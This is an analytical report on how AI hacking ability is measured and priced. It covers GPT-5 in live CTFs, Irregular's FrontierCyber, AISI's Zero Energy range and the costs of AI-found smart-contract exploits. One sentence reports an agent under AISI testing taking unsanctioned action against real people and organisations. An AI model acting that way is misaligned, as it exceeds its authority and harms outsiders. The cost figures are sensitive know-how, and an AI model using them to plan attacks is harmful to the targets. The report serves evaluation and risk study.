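Contest organisers write new problems and normally keep the solutions secret until the event ends, so models can't have memorised them. Everyone can also inspect the problems afterwards, which isn't possible with a private test.

In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in three live events. They pasted each challenge into ChatGPT or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a ChatGPT solution failed, they showed the model the error message and it corrected its answer. The results therefore measure GPT-5 with some human help. CTFtime's weight for each event is a rough guide to how demanding it was.

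| Event | CTFtime weight | GPT-5's place | Share of teams it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF qualifier | 96.29 | 25th of 368 | 93% |
| CorCTF | 82.00 | 49th of 474 | 90% |
| snakeCTF qualifier | 36.65 | 43rd of 518 | 92% |

GPT-5 beat almost the same share of teams at the easiest event as at the hardest, probably because harder events attract stronger teams. So a model could improve a lot and still beat the same share of teams if it entered a harder contest.

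The percentage also depends on which teams count. The 368 teams at the ASIS qualifier include only those that solved at least one challenge. GPT-5 beat about 97% of all 715 registered teams. It was in the top three for a third of the competition, then fell to 25th as human teams kept solving problems. The team ranked third in the world finished 24th, just above GPT-5, so one event is a poor guide even to the strength of a human team.

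In an earlier contest, how well AI teams did against humans depended heavily on the choice of problems. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) describes the event, which Hack The Box held in April 2025 for AI teams and 403 human teams. The AI teams did about as well as the humans on the easy challenges, solving 19 of 20, but the humans did far better on the final challenges, which took several steps.

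Human opponents are also a standard that changes over time, because many of them now use AI. Reworr and colleagues observed that at least a quarter of participants at one 2025 event did. If most teams use the latest model, that model competing alone may finish in the middle of the rankings, however good it is. And a model that already finishes first can't rank higher, even if it improves.

Evaluators can estimate a trend from live contests by ignoring the rankings and entering old and new models in the same contest, as Lee and colleagues' CTFusion allows. Suppose model A solves 10% of the problems at a spring contest and model B solves 20%. At a harder autumn contest, B solves 12% and a newer model, C, solves 30%. B's odds of success are 2.25 times A's, and C's are about 3.1 times B's, so C's odds are about 7 times A's. Comparing A's 10% with C's 30% would give a factor of only 3.9, because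 C faced harder problems. The method works only if model B is still available in the autumn, and an error in either comparison carries into the combined estimate.

Live events also give evaluators human solving times that would otherwise be expensive to collect. At the ASIS qualifier, 32 teams solved a cryptography problem called Empties. The median team took 5 hours 52 minutes and the fastest took 25 minutes, while GPT-5 Pro took 35 minutes. Cybench relies on the fastest team's time, but an evaluator with dozens of times doesn't have to. However, the clock starts when the organisers publish a problem, so a team's time includes any hours it spent asleep or on other problems.

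### Real systems with no planted flaw

In an ordinary test, the evaluator knows the solution because someone planted or documented the flaw. Irregular's FrontierCyber instead gives models a goal on a real phone, database, network or hosted service, with its normal defences in place. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints. If a model breaks in through a flaw that nobody knew about, it can't have remembered the solution.

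The disadvantage is that nobody knows beforehand how hard the task is. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* explains that Irregular predicts whether each challenge will be Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. The prediction depends on factors such as how much of the code the model can see, how thoroughly people have already searched it, how many steps an attack would take and how strong the defences are. The company adjusts these estimates after the runs based on what the models achieved, according to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*.

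A model can also earn partial credit, for example by finding a real flaw without reaching the goal. To detect partial progress, Irregular places markers that a model could see only by getting past a defence. One marker is a uniquely named app on a phone. A web browser shouldn't be able to detect which apps are installed, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits. Irregular then uses automated checks, human experts and a scoring agent that reads the transcripts to decide how much credit the run deserves.

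Real software changes constantly, so Irregular fixes each evaluation to a dated snapshot of the challenges, software versions and scoring rules. A snapshot can still get easier over time if someone publishes a flaw in one of its programs. Scores are comparable only if the models attempt the same snapshot at about the same time.

Irregular assessed GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cooperation and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on one snapshot of 226 challenges.

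| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 10-fold |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4-fold |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1-fold |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | can't be calculated |
| All challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) | 3.5-fold |

The gap of 23 percentage points has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra also exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

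The difficulty predictions were less successful. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard ones than on Medium ones. The Elite result is difficult to interpret because a system that no model has broken into may have no usable flaw.

Any growth rate estimated from these results would depend on the mix of easier and harder challenges. For illustration, if the models were three months apart, the odds of success would have doubled every 1.7 months overall, but every 0.9 months on Easy challenges and every 2.3 months on Medium ones.

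The snapshot matters because GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in its first assessment and 34 of 226 (15%) in a later one. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's score with the earlier result gives a 5.8-fold rise in the odds of success, while comparing it with the later result gives a 3.5-fold rise. If Irregular only added 29 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved the same 19 as before, it must have solved 15 of the 29 new ones. The new challenges may have been unusually easy, some of the old ones may have become easier, or Irregular may have run the model with a better scaffold.

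Public information can still help on a real target. GPT-5.6 Sol solved one challenge after finding a fix that the developers had added to the software's public code 55 minutes before the test began. Using such a fix is a realistic skill, but it differs from finding an unknown flaw. FrontierCyber also includes some old software versions with known flaws, so its overall score combines discovering flaws with exploiting known ones.

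A model can also benefit from earlier runs on the same target. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model using progress that a different model had already made on the target. Irregular starts every run from the same configuration, which should prevent this.

Realistic tests can also endanger outsiders. In July 2026, AISI found that an agent it was testing had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The agent had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developer's filters against hacking. Cutting off the internet lowers this risk and stops the agent from looking things up online, but it removes resources that a real attacker could use.

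### The Zero Energy range

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is private and has no planted route. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

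The agents had to gain administrator control over the company's research systems, starting with a connection to the network but no login. AISI gave them this goal and no further guidance. They had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth early. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it, though AISI says the model might have with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

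A memorised solution can't explain these successes, because even the range's designers didn't know of one. The models could still have used general knowledge and any published flaws in the software, which lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI reports that both Astra models also formed and tested their own ideas and built their own tools, which it hadn't seen models do in its earlier ranges.

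The error in the router's settings, which AISI's review had missed, made the range easier than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the agents in effect began as attackers who already had a foothold, though they had no passwords. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the models could have broken in from outside. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error doesn't explain why only the newer models succeeded. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

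Zero Energy had automated security software but no human defenders, so an agent could work for hours without anyone investigating its activity or cutting off its access. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours, long enough for a real security team to react if it noticed the intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh warning that the results don't show whether a model could evade a capable security team.

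The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, and one standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. A larger network would give an attacker more ways in but also more to search. AISI calls its results a floor on the models' abilities, since the models could do better with a larger budget, a better scaffold or human guidance. That floor applies to this network, and their success rate on a defended one could be lower.

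### Why none to all gives no growth rate

Zero Energy shows that the best models crossed a threshold, but not how far below or above it models were. Suppose a model needs an ability of 100 on some scale to solve the range, almost always succeeds above that level and almost always fails below it. A model at 95 would then score about the same as one at 50, and a model at 105 about the same as one at 200. Repeating the runs shows how reliably a model solves this one network, but not how much harder a network it could solve.

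Solving times allow only a limited comparison of the two successful models. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours, about 2.8 times GPT-6.2 Astra's. These times depend on server speed as well as on how well the model works, and GPT-5.6 Sol has no solving time.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The forecast may have failed because models improved faster than AISI expected, or because the range was easier than it thought. The router error makes the second explanation at least partly true.

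A series of ranges could give a growth rate if evaluators knew how hard each one was. AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much. The five months it took to build Zero Energy don't show how hard it is to attack, because building a network is a different task from breaking into it. The Last Ones takes a person about 20 hours, and a model first solved it in April 2026. If Zero Energy takes a person 40 hours, the length of the hardest range solved doubled once in the roughly seven months to November. If it takes 160 hours, the length doubled three times, or about every 2.3 months.

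The date when a model could first solve Zero Energy is also uncertain. AISI had already published another test of GPT-6 Astra in September, so a capable model may have existed before AISI first used the range. To estimate growth, evaluators would need several ranges with known human completion times, ready before any model can solve them. They would also need partial scores for models that fail.

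## What does an attack cost, and how firm are the figures?

GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network for a median of $168 in tokens. In October 2025, GPT-5 spent about ten times as much, $1,738, for each new smart-contract flaw it found, although robbing a small contract is a much easier task. Most of that money went on searching through thousands of contracts, nearly all without a flaw GPT-5 could use, whereas Astra had only one target.

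### Four different costs

The cost per run is the price of one attempt, usually counting only tokens. The cost per target is the cost per run multiplied by the number of attempts at each target, so under Best@8 it is eight times the cost per run. The cost per working exploit is the attacker's total spending, including spending on failed attempts, divided by the number of exploits that worked. Net profit is the revenue from the exploits minus total spending.

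Suppose an agent makes one attempt per target at a cost of *c*. If a share *v* of the targets have a flaw worth exploiting, and the agent exploits such a flaw with probability *s*, then on average

cost per working exploit = *c* / (*v* × *s*).

On a benchmark of contracts that thieves have already robbed, *v* is 1, so the search costs nothing. Huang and colleagues tested exploitation on 200 such contracts and told the agents which function was at fault. The last column below gives the cost of one full theft, counting two half-thefts as one. It is the cost of a run divided by the average share of the real thief's profit that the agent took.

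| Model | Cost per run | Average share taken | Cost per full theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.37 | 36.6% | $1.00 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | $0.11 | 3.6% | $3.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | $2.39 | 43.7% | $5.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $4.45 | 42.3% | $10.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.92 | 20.2% | $74 |

Kimi-K2.6 had the cheapest runs, but it succeeded so rarely that a full theft cost three times as much as with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million for about $480 in tokens, or roughly $120,000 for every dollar spent. A real thief could not expect that return, because the $480 excludes the cost of searching for targets.

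Gervais and Zhou include the cost of searching contracts that have no flaw. The most expensive model they used, OpenAI's o3-pro, cost $3.59 per run. They assumed that one contract in 1,000 has a flaw of the kind in their test set and that an attempt on such a contract succeeds 63% of the time. That works out to $3.59 / (0.001 × 0.63), or about $5,700 per working exploit. Their simulation, which also allows for delays, puts the attacker's break-even point at $6,000 per exploit.

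Defenders who use the same tool to collect rewards for reporting flaws need a flaw to be worth $60,000. One would expect a tenfold gap if the reward is about a tenth of the money at risk.

### The scan of 2,849 contracts

Xiao and colleagues directly measured the cost of searching contracts with no known flaws. They started with every contract deployed on Binance Smart Chain between 1 April and 1 October 2025, then applied four filters.

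| Filter | Contracts left |
|---|---|
| None | 9,437,874 |
| Follows the standard design for tokens | 73,542 |
| Traded at least once in September | 39,000 |
| Has published, verified source code | 23,500 |
| Has at least $1,000 available on exchanges | 2,849 |

The filters use public records, so they cost very little compared with running an agent, and they removed all but one contract in 3,300. At GPT-5's actual cost per contract, examining all 9.4 million would have cost about $11.5 million.

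On 3 October 2025, the team ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once each on every remaining contract, in simulation. Both models found two previously unknown flaws, together worth $3,694. One would have yielded about $2,500 and was in a token that shares part of each transaction with its holders. The other was in a service for launching new tokens.

Running GPT-5 once on each contract cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 per contract. It found two vulnerable contracts, so each find cost $1,738. Average revenue was $1,847 per exploit, which leaves an average profit of $109, or $218 for the whole scan.

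The profit also depends on which model searched for the flaws. Xiao and colleagues based their cost figures on GPT-5 because it was cheaper to run, and they don't report what Sonnet 4.5 cost. If Sonnet 4.5 cost over 6% more than GPT-5, its search lost money on the same two flaws.

The scan is also a strong control for memorisation, because neither contract had a published exploit that a model could have recalled or looked up. Familiarity with the kinds of flaw involved may still have helped the models, as Four Pillars, a blockchain research firm, pointed out on the day the study appeared. Both models ran on a single day, so the scan measures a level of capability, not a rate of growth.

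### Profit or loss?

Xiao and colleagues give no margin of error for the cost per find, but anyone can calculate one from their published numbers. If flawed contracts turn up independently of one another, the number of finds in a scan follows a Poisson distribution. When the long-run average is *μ* finds per scan, the chance of exactly *k* finds is

*P*(*k*) = e^(−*μ*) *μ*^*k* / *k*!.

With two finds, the 95% range for *μ* is about 0.24 to 7.2. The chance of two or more finds is 2.5% at the lower end, and the chance of two or fewer is 2.5% at the upper end.

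| | Low end | Observed | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average finds per scan | 0.24 | 2 | 7.2 |
| Cost per find | $14,000 | $1,738 | $480 |
| Result of a scan at $1,847 per find | $3,000 loss | $218 profit | $9,900 profit |

These data can't show whether the business is profitable. Even if the long-run average is exactly two flaws per scan, about 41% of scans would find one or none and lose money at $1,847 per flaw.

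Sonnet 4.5's success doesn't narrow the range much, because it examined the same contracts as GPT-5. The result does suggest that GPT-5 didn't find the two flaws by luck and that few others were easy to find, although two similar agents could have missed the same flaws.

Estimating the cost per find to within 20% would take about 100 finds. At the observed rate, that means scanning about 142,000 contracts, which would cost $174,000. Only 2,849 contracts from six months of activity passed the filters, so collecting enough on this blockchain would take about 25 years.

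The value of a find is even less certain than the number of finds. The first flaw would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when it exposed the most money, and the scan's profit would then have been about $17,000 instead of $218. One theft of $49,000, the median in Huang and colleagues' records, would pay for 14 scans. But those records cover only thefts that somebody noticed and wrote up, so they probably leave out many small ones.

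The rate of flaws could also differ on other blockchains. Four Pillars suggests that the team chose Binance Smart Chain because security failures are relatively common there. If so, a scan of a more mature blockchain would find fewer flaws per contract, though each might be worth more.

Xiao and colleagues call their operating costs a rough upper bound, because a real attacker could filter out more of the sound contracts before running an agent. Filtering out half the contracts without losing either flaw would halve the cost per find to $869 and raise the profit per find from $109 to $978.

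The $1,000 filter already looks too low. At $1.22 per run and one flaw per 1,425 contracts, finding a flaw costs about $1,738, so a contract is worth examining only if a flaw in it would yield more than that.

### Fewer tokens per exploit

The other reason Xiao and colleagues expect costs to fall is that newer models need fewer tokens. They compared four generations of Claude models, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, released about six months apart. Their main text says that the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70.2%. A caption in the same study gives 65.8% overall and an average of 22% per generation. The three figures have different implications:

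| Reported fall | Tokens still needed | Exploits for the same tokens | Time for tokens to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70.2% overall | 29.8% | 3.4 times as many | 3.4 months |
| 65.8% overall | 34.2% | 2.9 times as many | 3.9 months |
| 22% per generation, compounded | 47.5% | 2.1 times as many | 5.6 months |

The 22% seems to be the total fall of 65.8% divided evenly over the three steps between the four models, which gives 21.9%. It is almost certainly not a compound rate, which would be about 30% per generation.

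The 70.2% is probably left over from the first version of the study, from which Gizmodo reported a 70% fall. The team later moved the test window for Opus 4.5 to June, which left that model with fewer contracts and could easily have changed the median. They may have updated the caption but not the main text. Xiao and colleagues don't explain the difference, but 65.8% is the safer figure to use.

Both figures are approximate because the team estimated tokens by dividing the number of characters by four. They also cover only contracts that a model exploited. A newer model may exploit harder contracts that need more tokens, which would hide some of its gain in efficiency.

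The fall was steeper in dollars. Opus 4.5 cost a third as much per token as its immediate predecessor, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. If Opus 4 cost the same per token as that predecessor, a successful exploit with Opus 4.5 cost about 89% less than one with Opus 4.

The cost of a scan wouldn't necessarily fall by as much. All but two of GPT-5's 2,849 runs ended without an exploit, so the cost depends mainly on how long an agent works on a sound contract before it stops. A model that searches for longer could find more flaws but cost more per contract.

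### The price of longer attacks

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, Help Net Security reports. The model's median cost was $168, compared with $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget.

These medians cover only successful runs, as Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs succeeded, so its median covers every run. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, which would raise the cost per success to about $230 if failed runs cost the same as successful ones. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, so it has a cost per run but no cost per success.

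An attacker choosing among real companies would also have to pay to find one whose network the model could take over. If the model succeeded against one company in ten, and failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each success would cost $1,680 instead of $168. Failed runs could well cost more, because an agent that never reaches its goal keeps going until its budget runs out.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two of them with older closed models, which are available only through their developers. The first price column covers a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range. The second gives the average cost of the hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt.

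| Pair | Model | 100-million-token run | Cost per task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | $85 | $15.17 |
| A | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 | $6.12 |
| B | Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | $85 | $12.50 |
| B | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The tasks differ between the pairs, so GLM-5.2's $6.12 isn't comparable with DeepSeek V4-Pro's $0.28. The open-weight model solved the same tasks as the closed model for 40% of the cost in one pair and about 2% in the other. But both models in each pair solved these tasks every time, so they were probably the easier ones.

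The first column gives the price of 100 million tokens, which may not be enough to complete an attack. Even a $1.19 run is poor value if it stalls before reaching anything useful to the attacker. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Even the $85 figure depends on how the developer charges for repeated text. An agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step, and Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens for new input to Opus 4.5 but only $0.50 for input it has recently processed. At the full input price, 100 million tokens would cost $500, so most of the tokens in the $85 run must have been repeated text. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers but calculated costs from the developers' advertised prices, so its actual costs may have differed.

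An attacker can also save money by waiting for open-weight models to match today's best closed models at hacking. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The attacker can also use them without the developer's monitoring.

### What the figures leave out

Competition alone could erase the scan's profit. Four days after the models' discovery, a thief exploited the flaw in the token-launching service. An anonymous rescuer recovered the money at risk from the other flaw and returned it to its owners while Xiao and colleagues were still arranging a rescue. An attacker who reached only one of the two flaws in time would have lost money, because neither was worth the $3,476 cost of the scan.

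Gervais and Zhou used past attacks to estimate how delay affects the chance of exploiting a flaw. In their simulations, someone who detects a flaw immediately has an 86–89% chance of exploiting it successfully, but after a seven-day delay the chance is 6–21%. Even an 87% chance would cut the scan's expected revenue to about $3,200, less than the scan cost. Their estimate assumes that rivals don't have the same tool. As more attackers and defenders use AI, attackers will probably have less time to exploit each flaw.

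None of the figures includes the human labour needed to build the program around the model, choose targets, check results and turn stolen tokens into spendable money. The scan's $218 profit wouldn't pay for a day of a programmer's time. A real thief might also have to pay to borrow the starting money that the benchmark supplies.

Labour costs matter less for larger thefts, and human help can also raise revenue. Four Pillars argues that hackers working with a model would achieve far more than the model alone, because they can follow up partial clues that count as failures on a benchmark.

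Safeguards make attacks more expensive, but these tests don't measure by how much. AISI disabled them for Zero Energy, while a criminal using the public version of a leading model would have to get past its filters and avoid a ban. The added cost is much lower with open-weight models. AISI says safeguards barely impeded its tests of these models, apart from occasional refusals by DeepSeek V4-Pro. Help Net Security reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027.

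Cost figures that cover only successful runs leave out the cost of failed ones, which on some targets account for all the spending. In the 110 unprofitable runs by Peng, Wu and Zhou, the agents mostly read code and queried the blockchain without settling on a plan. If the runs were independent, zero successes in 110 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. A working exploit would then cost at least 30 times as much as a single run, even though every target had a real flaw.

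All these prices also go out of date quickly. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so the rate for hacking may differ. If the same rate applied, GPT-5's scan would have cost about $270 a year later.

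The Decoder argues that Anthropic's models have become more expensive to use with each generation, even when the listed price per token stays the same. This can be consistent with Roodman's trend, which tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed level of performance rather than the bill for the latest model.

Without a later scan, we can't tell which effect has mattered more for smart contracts. When Cheng and colleagues updated SCONE-bench in May 2026, they reported how much newer models could steal from contracts with known flaws, but not what it would cost to find new flaws.
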